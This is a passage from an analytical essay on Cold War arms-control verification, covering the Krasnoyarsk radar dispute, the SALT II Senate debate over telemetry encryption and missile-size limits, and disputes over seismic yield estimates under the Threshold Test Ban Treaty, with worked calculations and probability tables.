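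After Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, his government offered to stop work on the radar if the United States stopped modernizing radars in Greenland and Britain. He later proposed turning the site into an international space center. The United States insisted that the Soviets dismantle it, and Gorbachev agreed in September 1989. A month later, his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation". In 1992, the United States agreed in principle that the Russians could turn what was left into a furniture factory.

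The radar proves that the Soviet government would knowingly break a treaty even when it expected to be seen, which is strong evidence against the assumption that the prospect of exposure is enough to deter cheating. It does not, however, support the case for stricter detection. Koch and colleagues, who generally want more verification, conclude that on-site inspection would not have found the radar any sooner. American satellites found it later than planners had expected, but long before it could operate, so the monitoring met the "adequate" standard of the 1970s.

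The case supports Iklé's view that the response to a violation matters most, though it ended better than he might have predicted. Washington held to its demand for six years under two presidents, even though its allies doubted that the violation was very serious. It never imposed a penalty aimed specifically at the radar. Gorbachev probably gave way in large part because he wanted better relations, and an earlier Soviet leader might have held out.

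Americans on both sides interpreted the Krasnoyarsk radar to fit their existing views. Three Democratic congressmen who visited in 1987 reported that it was badly suited to running a missile defense and too far from completion to count as a violation yet. Koch and colleagues reply that the rule was meant to catch such radars before they were finished. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and suggested a year later that the Soviets might be preparing a nationwide defense. In his book for SIPRI, published during this dispute, Krass warned of the tendency "to use evidence to reinforce existing attitudes rather than to challenge them".

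### Gallagher's account

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher made that tendency part of a general explanation in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), which follows the negotiations over a nuclear test ban from Eisenhower to Clinton. She was not neutral, since in 2000 she was executive director of the government task force seeking support for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. But her account is less flattering to supporters of arms control than the charge that opponents simply invent problems.

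Gallagher's earlier dissertation, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990), separated two kinds of politics. One comes from the problem itself, because two rival states have to judge each other's conduct without a referee, and each fears that the other will use the arrangements to cheat or spy. The other comes from people who use verification arguments to get the security policy they want. She found that treaties succeed when the important players at home and abroad want an agreement and think workable verification won't have too many drawbacks. Treaties fail partly because verification is hard, and partly because opponents of significant arms control make it harder in order to block agreement.

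So Gallagher accepts the blocking charge as part of the explanation. Her later article *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes two ways opponents can block a treaty. They can make sure that any treaty the other country would sign will fail in the Senate, or that the Senate's terms are ones the other country won't accept. Opponents can do this without demanding anything technically impossible, as long as two demands can each be met separately but not together.

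She also traces sincere disagreements about verification to rival beliefs about nuclear strategy. In 1961, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that the main danger was military forces that tempted one side to strike first, and their school considered satellites good enough to verify limited agreements. They treated a suspected breach as a reason to negotiate further, to find out why it had happened and how to fix it. Reagan's officials thought the main danger was the Soviet leadership. They believed it was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, which would make even a minor breach a warning.

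Supporters also shape the verification debate politically. They need votes from both parties, so they like to present a treaty as a technical question for experts. Gallagher thinks this often backfires, because it lets opponents with political or parochial motives answer with technical claims that nobody can disprove. Roberts criticizes supporters more harshly, writing that groups favoring arms control showed little interest in violations, often because they felt they had to defend the treaties, while groups on the other side seized on every allegation.

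In Gallagher's account, agreement comes from slowly building coalitions of people who support the same measures for different reasons. An inspection clause may reassure one senator about cheating, give another a reason to vote with his president, and interest the intelligence agencies because of what else they might learn. Her view is difficult to refute because almost any mixture of honest and tactical arguments would fit it. And even if both camps use verification politically, they may not do so equally.

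### Four observations that separate the views

Objectors' own accounts of their motives can't decide between these views. Senator Jon Kyl defended his 1999 vote against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on its merits, as either a sincere or a tactical critic would have done. Objectors' demands and their later actions are better evidence.

| Question | Blocking tactic | Sincere strictness | Politics on both sides |
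| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could anyone meet the demand? | No, and the objector knows it | Usually yes, or the objector openly rejects any treaty on the subject | It depends on what the coalition needs |
| Would undetected cheating matter? | The objector leaves the harm vague | The objector can describe the harm | Each camp answers from its view of the adversary |
| What did objectors do once the other side met the demand? | They made a new one | They supported the treaty, or kept to another objection they had already stated | Some changed sides and others did not |
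| Did they apply the same standard to treaties they liked? | No | Yes | Both camps relaxed it |

One person can give different answers to the first question. Bryan Smith, a former Senate intelligence staffer who helped Republicans assess the New START treaty in 2010, still wanted a stronger successor a decade later. In *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020), he asked for measures that were plainly attainable in 1991, when Moscow accepted them in the START treaty. They included permanent monitors outside a missile factory and a ban on encrypting telemetry, the radio data that missiles send back during test flights. But Smith also discounted Russia's apparent compliance with New START, partly by repeating Amrom Katz's unanswerable point that nobody has ever found anything successfully hidden.

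Smith's complaint about inspections is also too strong. New START allowed ten warhead inspections a year, and he wrote that even perfect results could not logically show that the whole force complied. But inspections could still make large-scale cheating risky. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one in a year, and about 96 percent over three years. These odds assume Russia could not remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrived. His other objection, that both countries could legally build up a reserve of warheads and load them quickly in a crisis, doesn't depend on cheating.

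An objector who thinks undetected cheating would matter should be able to describe the largest program that monitors would miss and how it would help the violator. This is easy for biological weapons, because the Soviets ran such a program. But for the 150 silos, the Heritage Foundation conceded in its own study that the United States would have noticed the missiles.

The Krasnoyarsk case partly answers the third question, though the United States was demanding an end to a violation rather than better monitoring. In 1988, the United States said it could not conclude START while the radar stood. After Gorbachev agreed to dismantle it, President George H. W. Bush's administration relaxed the condition to reasonable progress on the demolition, and Bush signed START in 1991 before the work was finished. The administration also wanted START, which would have made it easier to accept the Soviet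 concession. Smith gives an example of new information that could justify a new demand: senators voting on New START did not know that Russia was already preparing to break the INF Treaty.

The Reagan administration does badly on the last question. Reagan told Congress in March 1987 that compliance with past agreements was "an essential prerequisite" for new ones. Nine months later he signed the INF Treaty, while the radar was still standing. Koch and colleagues want to "verify but still don't trust", yet they think the Biological Weapons Convention may be worth having for the norm it sets, even though states will inevitably violate it. These positions can be consistent, because the United States had already given up the weapons that the convention bans. A treaty that would make it give up weapons it relies on is a bigger risk, and someone can reasonably ask for more proof before accepting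 it.

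## Was the verification demanded for SALT II attainable?

It is easier to judge whether anyone could have met the critics' demands for SALT II than for most treaties, because the text sets exact limits and the critics identified specific ones they thought the United States could not monitor. Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty in Vienna on June 18, 1979. It provided for no on-site inspection, so each side would rely on its own national technical means until the treaty expired at the end of 1985.

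### What the treaty limited

SALT II, as reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, capped each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, each side could have only 1,200 launchers for missiles whose warheads could hit separate targets, and only 820 of those could be on land. At the signing, the Soviet Union declared 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States declared 2,283, so to reach the lower limit the Soviets would have had to give up 254 and the Americans 33.

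Other provisions limited the quality of the weapons. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental missile. Existing types could carry no more warheads than they had carried in tests, which meant ten for the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, and six for the SS-19. A protocol that would expire at the end of 1981 barred both sides from deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea.

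### Counting launchers

Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large, and American satellites could photograph them. According to the Mershon Center, the newest satellites could pick out objects between six inches and a foot across from 100 miles up in good weather. The treaty's supporters sometimes claimed more. *The Battle Over Verification* (Bennett and Kupperman, 1979) presents opposing sides of the question, and in it Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that the cameras could capture details "as small as a golf ball". Silos are much larger, so detecting them didn't require that resolution.

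Some of the treaty's opponents agreed about silos. In the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979), a collection of quotations from both camps, the strategist Edward Luttwak accepts that the United States could still "identify and count large, fixed objects" such as uncamouflaged silos, but he considers everything else uncertain.

A satellite can't see how many warheads are on a missile inside a silo, so the negotiators wrote counting rules. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The rules also treated all intercontinental missile launchers in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as launchers of such missiles. American analysts therefore didn't have to find out what was in each silo.

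The Mershon Center's writers, who thought the treaty verifiable, conceded that the Soviets might manage to hide 100 extra missiles of an existing type, about 4 percent of the permitted total. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) reported that the United States could monitor most of the counting limits with "high or high-moderate confidence", as long as the Soviets kept to their current practices.

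Charles Kupperman, who wrote against the treaty in the exchange with Bennett, replied that it limited launchers, not missiles, and that the Soviets could stockpile spare missiles under a roof. He was right, although the treaty did ban storing extra missiles at launch sites and developing equipment to reload silos quickly. He was mostly objecting to what the negotiators had chosen to limit.

### How telemetry reveals a missile's weight

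Photographs can show a missile's length, but not its launch weight or throw-weight. American analysts listened to the telemetry from its test flights to learn these. The Mershon Center mentions fuel flow as one reading they could use to work out both weights.

Analysts can estimate a missile's weight from telemetry that shows its acceleration and how much fuel it has burned. In a simplified case, the engine pushes with constant force, so the missile's acceleration rises as it burns fuel and gets lighter. Suppose the missile burns 60 tons of fuel between two readings, while the acceleration produced by the engine rises from 15 to 45 meters per second squared. The same force now produces three times the acceleration, so the missile must weigh a third of what it did. The 60 tons of burned fuel were the other two-thirds, so the missile weighed 90 tons at the first reading and 30 at the second.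 In general, if the missile burns *F* tons while its acceleration rises from *a*₁ to *a*₂, its weight at the first reading was *F* × *a*₂ / (*a*₂ − *a*₁). Analysts can do the same for the last stage, just before its engine stops, to estimate how much payload it is carrying.

A radar can also track the missile's acceleration, but that gives only the ratio of the two weights, three to one in this case. To get the weights themselves, the analyst needs to know how much fuel the missile burned. Without telemetry, he would have to estimate that from its size.

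### What the treaty said about encryption

Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator from New Hampshire and a determined opponent of the treaty, wrote in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980) that Soviet engineers began encrypting telemetry on a large scale in 1974.

Article XV renewed the 1972 promises not to interfere with national technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment. An attached understanding let each side encrypt telemetry, except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

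This compromise had an obvious weakness. Daniel Christman pointed out in *The Selling of SALT* that the Soviets could say the data they had encrypted had nothing to do with the treaty, and the Americans couldn't tell without reading it. Christman, an army officer, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty unamended, but he thought a ban on all encryption would have been much easier to enforce.

The complete ban on encryption that critics demanded was technically easy because it needed no new technology, and Moscow accepted one in the START treaty of 1991. But it may have been politically unattainable in 1979, when Brezhnev might well have refused it. Newsweek's *The Key SALT Issue* (1979) reported that encryption was the last disputed issue in the talks by April of that year.

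Citing press reports, Humphrey wrote that the Soviets had encrypted more than 70 percent of the telemetry from a January 1980 test of a new submarine missile, which he called a direct violation. But the percentage alone doesn't establish a violation, because under the treaty's wording that depends on what the encrypted telemetry contained.

### The listening posts in Iran

The Iranian revolution closed two American listening posts near the Soviet border in early 1979. The posts had tracked the low-altitude flight of missiles launched from Tyuratam, a test range in Soviet Central Asia. Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) reported that the posts, along with satellites, had helped determine the length, diameter and launch weight of Soviet missiles.

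Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the United States had lost a warning system that was "absolutely critical" to verification. He called it "fraudulent" to claim that posts in Turkey could do the same job, because the Caucasus Mountains blocked signals from the early part of each flight. Bennett, on the other side, acknowledged that the Turkish posts were older and farther away and missed some valuable data.

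The United States still had satellites that could detect the heat of a launch and a powerful radar in the Aleutian Islands that tracked the warheads as they came down. *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears* (The Press, 1979) reported that in April the administration released data showing it had tracked an SS-18 from Tyuratam to the Kamchatka Peninsula without help from Iran. The data were good evidence that the United States could still follow a test, but they didn't show how well it could measure the missile's engines in the first minutes of flight.

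The administration told reporters it had a plan to make up for the loss. "It doesn't get it all back," an aide told Newsweek, "but it's sufficient." Officials said much of their case was too secret to discuss, which made it hard for outsiders to judge. Bennett listed some possibilities: better equipment in Turkey, U-2 aircraft, small rockets that would fly alongside the tests, and eventually more satellites. Kupperman replied that Turkey would not let the U-2s use its airspace without Soviet permission.

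The critics' best argument about Iran was how long it would take to make up for the lost monitoring posts. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, had reportedly said it would take five years. On that estimate, the United States would have recovered in 1984, when the treaty had less than two years left.

Luttwak went further and said Turner had testified that the treaty itself could not be reliably verified for five years. Whatever Turner said in closed session, in an August 1 letter to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (CIA, 1979) he judged that the United States could monitor most provisions closely enough to be sure that cheating would not bring the Soviets "a substantial strategic advantage". He expected the Soviets to decide that cheating on the few less easily monitored provisions wasn't worth the risk.

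The Carter administration's standard was adequate verification, and Carter told Congress in June that there was "no doubt" the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation that might affect the strategic balance. Turner's letter supports a weaker claim, because for some provisions he relied on Soviet caution rather than detection.

### Five percent and ten percent

The critics' best example was the rule on new missiles. The treaty counted a missile as new if it differed from existing missiles in its number of stages or type of fuel, or by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Humphrey wrote that American estimates of the volumes of Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10 percent. He asked how anyone could verify a 5 percent change from a baseline known only to within 10 percent.

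The question compares uncertainty about a missile's volume with the treaty's 5 percent limit, which applied to length and diameter, not volume. A missile is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its length and on the square of its diameter. If the Soviets had increased both dimensions by the permitted 5 percent, the volume would have grown by 1.05³ − 1, or almost 16 percent. An error of about 3 percent in each dimension can produce an error of 10 percent in the volume. The Americans could therefore have been as uncertain about volume as Humphrey said and still have known the length and diameter to within the treaty's limit.

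Of the four measurements, length was probably the easiest to check. On a missile 80 feet long and 8 feet across, 5 percent of the length is four feet, but 5 percent of the diameter is only about five inches. That is slightly smaller than the smallest object the Mershon Center thought a satellite could pick out, though analysts could presumably do better by comparing many photographs.

Humphrey's point is stronger for the two weights. An analyst who can't read the telemetry has to estimate the fuel from the missile's volume, so a 10 percent error in the volume becomes roughly a 10 percent error in the weight.

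Even then, the kind of error matters. A bathroom scale that always reads 10 percent too high will still show correctly that someone has gained 5 percent. Similarly, a constant error wouldn't have stopped the Americans from noticing a change between an old missile and a new one, provided they measured both with the same equipment. Losing Iran may have done the most harm here, because analysts had measured the existing missiles partly from Iran and would have to measure any new ones without it, so the errors might no longer cancel out.

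Repeated measurements reduce errors that vary randomly from flight to flight. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told senators that a new missile needs some 20 to 30 test flights. If each flight gave a weight with a random error of 10 percent, comparing the average from 25 flights of the old missile with that from 25 flights of the new one would reduce the error in the comparison to about 3 percent. The table shows how often analysts would then measure an increase of more than 5 percent, assuming normally distributed errors.

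| True increase in weight | Chance of measuring over 5%, if the comparison has a 10% error | Chance of measuring over 5%, if it has a 3% error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 31% | 5% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 95% |
| 20% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 99% | Over 99% |

These figures are illustrative, and real intelligence errors rarely follow such a simple pattern. But they show that Humphrey was right about small breaches. Analysts can't reliably distinguish a 5 percent change from a 6 percent one unless their measurement error is well below 1 percent. With the poorer measurements, they would also have suspected almost a third of the missiles that hadn't changed. They would probably have detected a 20 percent increase, though, even with a 10 percent error.

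### Would a breach have mattered?

The Soviets would have gained very little from a missile slightly over the limit. A bigger payload is attractive mainly because it can hold more warheads, and the treaty capped those separately. It even limited how many maneuvers a missile could make to release warheads during a test, whether or not it released any. American radars and ships near the impact area could watch for these maneuvers.

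It would have mattered more if the Soviets had passed off a whole new missile as an old one. Humphrey expected five new Soviet missiles, and the SS-19 was a worrying precedent. The Soviets first tested it in early 1973, but even with the Iranian posts working, American intelligence took until early 1975 to estimate its size confidently enough to raise the matter. That two-year delay was long, but much shorter than the roughly ten years Brown said it took to develop a missile.

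The 5 percent rule also did not limit accuracy, which worried American planners more than a small increase in size because accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Christman explains that national technical means could not monitor the gyroscopes and computers that make a missile accurate, so the negotiators limited size, weight, stages and fuel. The need for verification had therefore weakened the treaty before it reached the Senate, since the Soviets could legally put a much better guidance system into a missile with the same dimensions.

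Another of Humphrey's complaints was easier to resolve. The treaty used the weight of the SS-19 as the dividing line between "light" and "heavy" missiles but never stated that weight. The two governments were able to declare exact numbers of launchers, so they could also have declared this weight if Moscow had been willing.

### Limits that were close to uncheckable

Supporters admitted that the United States could hardly verify some provisions, including those on cruise missiles. A country can rely on a cruise missile without testing it to its full range, so nobody could infer the range from watching the tests. An outside observer also couldn't tell whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Mershon Center answered that the Soviets were about ten years behind in this technology, so they could do little cheating before the limits expired.

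The Backfire bomber was a similar case. It was outside the treaty's ceilings, and the Mershon Center thought the Soviets could probably hide changes that extended its range. Brezhnev promised Carter that the Soviets would not increase its range in a way that let it strike the United States, and would build no more than 30 a year. The production limit was much easier to check by satellite than the range limit.

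The Senate Intelligence Committee also found that the United States could monitor some provisions with only low confidence, though its public report did not name them. It warned that these ratings described the uncertainty of the monitoring, not its military importance. The committee gave the skeptics some support by confirming that, during the first SALT agreement, officials who needed intelligence about possible Soviet violations had not always received it. Conservatives already distrusted the official estimates, particularly since the 1976 "Team B" exercise, in which outside experts accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet threat.

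But the committee concluded that, overall, the treaty made it easier to monitor the Soviet weapons it covered, because without a treaty the Soviets could hide whatever they liked. This is probably the supporters' best argument. The United States had to watch Soviet missiles anyway, so monitoring under the treaty should be compared with monitoring without one, not with perfect monitoring.

The argument continued after the report came out. Mohr (1979), in *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact*, wrote that the report contained no firm conclusion on whether the United States could verify the treaty. The White House (1979) said in a statement the same day that the findings confirmed that the treaty was "adequately verifiable", a phrase the committee had not used.

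### What the doubters wanted

Howard Baker, a Republican senator from Tennessee, told reporters in April that he was "leaning against" the treaty and saw no way to "legitimately say that treaty can be verified". Newsweek's report of his remarks does not mention anything that would have changed his mind.

John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, was much more specific. He had spent hundreds of hours on verification, and many colleagues looked to him for guidance. In April, he planned to put forward three proposals in a speech, but dropped them after Carter spent half an hour on the telephone talking him out of it. By July, according to Time, he was considering three reservations to the treaty:

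- The Senate would urge Moscow not to encrypt any telemetry.
- The administration would have to tell Congress whenever it complained to the Soviets about possible cheating.
- Moscow would have to announce all its intercontinental missile tests in advance, so that American ships, planes and satellites could be in position.

The first was only a request, and Moscow had no say over the second. The third, notice of test launches, went beyond the treaty, which exempted most tests that stayed inside a country's own territory. State Department aides thought the Soviets would probably refuse, and the treaty's supporters feared that such an amendment would kill the treaty. Yet the United States already announced its own tests, and in 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of launches. Glenn wanted something useful and attainable, though he might not have got it in 1979.

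*SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979), published in *Aviation Week*, reported that senators increasingly thought adequate verification was possible and were starting to demand higher defense spending in return for their support. The article also reported a demand by Henry Jackson that had little to do with monitoring. That July, he wanted to see the memos and cables between the negotiators and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which would show what military advice the negotiators had received.

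Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, wanted the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Alexander Haig, the former NATO commander, agreed that the budget was inadequate and urged the Senate to hold up the treaty. Barry Goldwater, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, had changed his mind since March and now considered the treaty verifiable, but he still intended to vote against it.

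Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, came to support SALT II. He told senators in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979) that he had withheld judgment because of the loss of the Iranian posts. Secret briefings in Washington then satisfied him that no militarily significant violation would go undetected.

The shift to defense spending was not complete. The week Marsh's article appeared, Time quoted Senator Joseph Biden, who thought the treaty was verifiable, predicting that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the committee's vote. But when Carter (1979) replied to a group of senators that December, in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, he began with their comments on his five-year defense program, the terms of the treaty and the military balance.

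### The vote that never happened

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that month. On January 3, 1980, the White House (1980) announced that Carter had asked the Senate's majority leader to delay consideration of the treaty. He had hoped for a floor debate early in the year and a vote in the spring, according to *Delay on SALT* (Southerland, 1980). The full Senate never voted on the treaty. People in Washington disagreed at the time about whether it had already been dying.

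SALT II never took effect, but both governments said for a time that they would respect its limits. Reagan abandoned the limits in 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, his reasons included a second new type of Soviet missile, the SS-25, and encrypted telemetry. Critics had predicted both problems in 1979. American monitoring had at least detected the missile well enough to support an accusation.

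Bennett had no doubt that the verification argument was a tactic. He wrote in July 1979 that opponents had scared the public with sensational charges, which he called "a clever tactic" for defeating the treaty. The evidence for that is mixed. Humphrey's 5 percent standard was unattainable for small changes, but the two governments had written it into the treaty, and he was asking whether the United States could enforce the limit as written. An honest reply would have been that the rule would catch large changes and miss small ones. The administration instead hoped, in Newsweek's words, to persuade 67 senators that the treaty was "airtight", which invited questions like Humphrey's.

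The move from verification to defense spending doesn't prove that verification was a pretext either. A senator who gets a good answer to one worry can reasonably turn to the next, and the senators who talked about spending in July were not necessarily the ones who had talked about Iran in April. Goldwater, the clearest individual case, did almost the opposite of what Bennett described. He gave up the verification argument and openly kept opposing the treaty. Kupperman was just as frank, writing that a bad agreement "does not cease to be a bad agreement by being wholly verifiable". Humphrey thought the biggest problem was enforcement, which he said depended on American military strength, so better listening posts would not have won him over.

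Bennett's charge is more plausible against Graham, though Graham was probably right about the mountains. He made his attack in a speech sponsored by the Coalition for Peace Through Strength, which also argued that nothing in SALT II would slow the Soviet drive for military supremacy. Reopening the Iranian posts would not have met that objection.

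## Were doubts about measuring Soviet nuclear tests exaggerated?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had only one limit that mattered, whereas SALT II had dozens of provisions that critics could move between. The treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (the energy an explosion releases) of more than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on July 3, 1974, but the Senate did not approve it until September 1990. American seismologists could easily detect explosions of that size, but there was disagreement about how accurately they could measure the yield.

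### How the limit was set and why the treaty waited

Van der Vink and Paine, who favored a complete ban on nuclear tests, write that the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency first recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the figure because he had learned overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could readily monitor any of the three limits, and the highest interfered least with the American weapons program.

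The two countries agreed to observe the limit from 1976, which gave them almost two years to test larger warheads first. A companion treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same limit to single nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate that July.

President Carter then withdrew them. He wanted a complete ban, and supporters of a complete ban feared that opponents would use the smaller treaty to attach conditions that ruled it out. Supporters of arms control were therefore responsible for the first few years of delay. Both governments said they were keeping to the limit in the meantime.

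### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first measure the P wave, usually the first wave to arrive at a distant station. Its magnitude is the logarithm of its height divided by the length of one cycle, plus a correction for distance. They average this over many stations and then convert the result into a yield with a formula:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield) + site correction

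American seismologists had worked out *a* and *b* from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The site correction was necessary because the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and absorbs less. The same explosion therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so applying the Nevada formula without a correction overestimates Soviet yields.

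The United States had known this since the mid-1960s. In 1965, it set off a nuclear explosion, LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island where the deep rock is also cool. The announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the Nevada formula put it at 300.

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force center that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration complained privately to Moscow, which rejected the charge. In 1977, the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a site correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating any Soviet test.

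The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) uses a site correction of 0.35 magnitude units in some of its calculations. The American value of *b* was classified, but suppose it was 0.8. Without a correction, a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like 150 × 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 410 kilotons. With half the correction, it would still look like about 250 kilotons.

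Critics of the treaty suspected that the correction was political. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a Heritage Foundation paper, complained that the Carter White House had ordered a new method that cut the estimates in half. It quoted Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who said that by the original criteria some Soviet tests had appeared to be "as high as 400 kilotons". The uncorrected formula would have given a similar figure for a legal test. The LONGSHOT result also came nine years before the treaty, so nobody invented the problem to excuse the Soviets.

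An intelligence agency that fears missing a violation can reasonably prefer to guess high, but a deliberately high estimate is a poor basis for accusing another country of cheating.

### What "a factor of two" meant

Even with the right correction, measurements of the same explosion vary. Officials described the uncertainty in American estimates as "a factor of two". For a test of exactly 150 kilotons, this means 95 percent of measurements should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and over half between 118 and 190.

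Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the American side in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test the United States measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", really have been as high as 300 or as low as 75. The 95 percent referred to the whole range, and 300 was at the edge of it, but a senator could easily have concluded that a 300-kiloton test would normally pass as legal.

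Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or below, and was just as likely to be measured at more than 600. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan raised the possibility of such overestimates at a hearing, and Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Livermore weapons laboratory, agreed that a test of 300 or 350 kilotons might well look like 450 or 500.

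They are right about Barker's statement, but the figure of 1 in 40 makes cheating look riskier than it was. A cheat could get away with a reading above 150 kilotons if it was close enough to the limit that nobody could confidently accuse him. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to a police radar and suggested that it would take a reading of about 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. The table shows how often a test's reading would exceed 190 kilotons, assuming the errors are random and the site correction is right.

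| Actual yield | Chance of a reading over 190, with a factor of 2 | With a factor of 1.5 | With a factor of 1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 kilotons (legal) | 25% | 13% | 4% |
| 200 kilotons | 56% | 60% | 65% |
| 300 kilotons | 90% | 99% | Over 99% |

By this standard, a single 300-kiloton test had about a 1 in 10 chance of not being identified as a violation. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a quarter of tests at the limit would have looked like violations, so better accuracy would have helped mostly by reducing false alarms. It would have made little difference to the chance of catching a 200-kiloton test.

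The odds of detecting repeated cheating are harder to judge. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that two 300-kiloton tests had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of both measuring 150 kilotons or below, and three tests had about a 1 in 64,000 chance. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but the office also stated that most of the uncertainty about Soviet tests came from the site correction, which would be wrong in the same direction every time.

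The Soviets could have exploited such an error only if they knew it was in their favor. They knew the true yields of their own tests, and the Americans were accusing them of exceeding the limit. If the Soviets were complying, they could infer from the accusations that the Americans were overestimating the yields.

### Combining methods

Seismologists could reduce the random error by also measuring Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface of the Earth, and Lg waves, which travel through the upper crust. The errors in the three measurements are largely independent, so when one is too high the others often are not. If each of *Z* independent methods is uncertain by a factor of *K*, their average is uncertain by a factor of *K*^(1/√*Z*). When *K* is 2, averaging two methods reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and averaging three reduces it to about 1.5.

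The American government did not formally adopt the combined method, so officials kept telling policymakers that the uncertainty was a factor of two. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most seismologists thought the achievable uncertainty for large Soviet tests was closer to a factor of 1.5.

Averaging does not reduce a systematic error. If a hundred stations had measured LONGSHOT's P waves and everyone had used the Nevada formula, the average estimate would still have been about 300 kilotons. Removing the error requires calibration, which means measuring the seismic waves from an explosion of known yield at the same site. The study expected that calibration would make seismic estimates of large Soviet tests accurate to within a factor of 1.3, as estimates of Nevada tests already were.

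Under the 1974 treaty, each country would tell the other, after ratification, the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct testing area. The United States declined to ratify the treaty partly because it couldn't measure Soviet tests well enough, but without ratification it didn't receive the data that would have helped it do so. The two countries finally exchanged the data in June 1988.

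Critics rightly answered that the Soviets could report false yields and that the treaty gave the United States no way to check them. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that many experts doubted the value of data that nobody could validate. It was therefore sensible to ask for an independent measurement at the Soviet test site, at least once or twice.

### The "likely" violations

President Reagan said in March 1983 that there was "every reason to believe" the Soviets had violated the treaty many times. But in his formal report to Congress the following January, he acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous and called some of the tests "likely" violations. The administration repeated the charge for years.

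The critics' best evidence was an increase in the power of Soviet tests at one site in Kazakhstan. According to *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, tests there after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those between 1976 and 1978. Nevada's geology doesn't affect this comparison, because all the tests were at the same place. If the earlier tests were at the treaty's limit, the later ones were around 300 kilotons. If the later ones were at the limit, the Soviets had spent more than two years testing at only half of what the treaty allowed. The paper describes this second possibility as one that "strains credulity", given the Soviets' record.

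The question was fair, but the comparison shows only that yields rose, not how high they were. One possible explanation, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, was that the Soviets had moved their larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan. The office also pointed out that a government hiding violations would hardly have offered to let Americans calibrate the site, because calibration would also improve estimates of past tests.

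Yield estimates also suggested Soviet compliance. Using the correction of 0.35, Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated that the six largest Kazakhstan tests from 1976 to 1986 had yields between 140 and 161 kilotons, averaging almost exactly 150. With a smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but so did about as many American tests when measured the same way. The two governments had also agreed in advance that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

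Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, likewise blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for the geology. Even statisticians at the Livermore laboratory, whose leaders had opposed a test ban, found that the Soviets seemed to be observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. Nordyke reported this to the Senate in February 1987.

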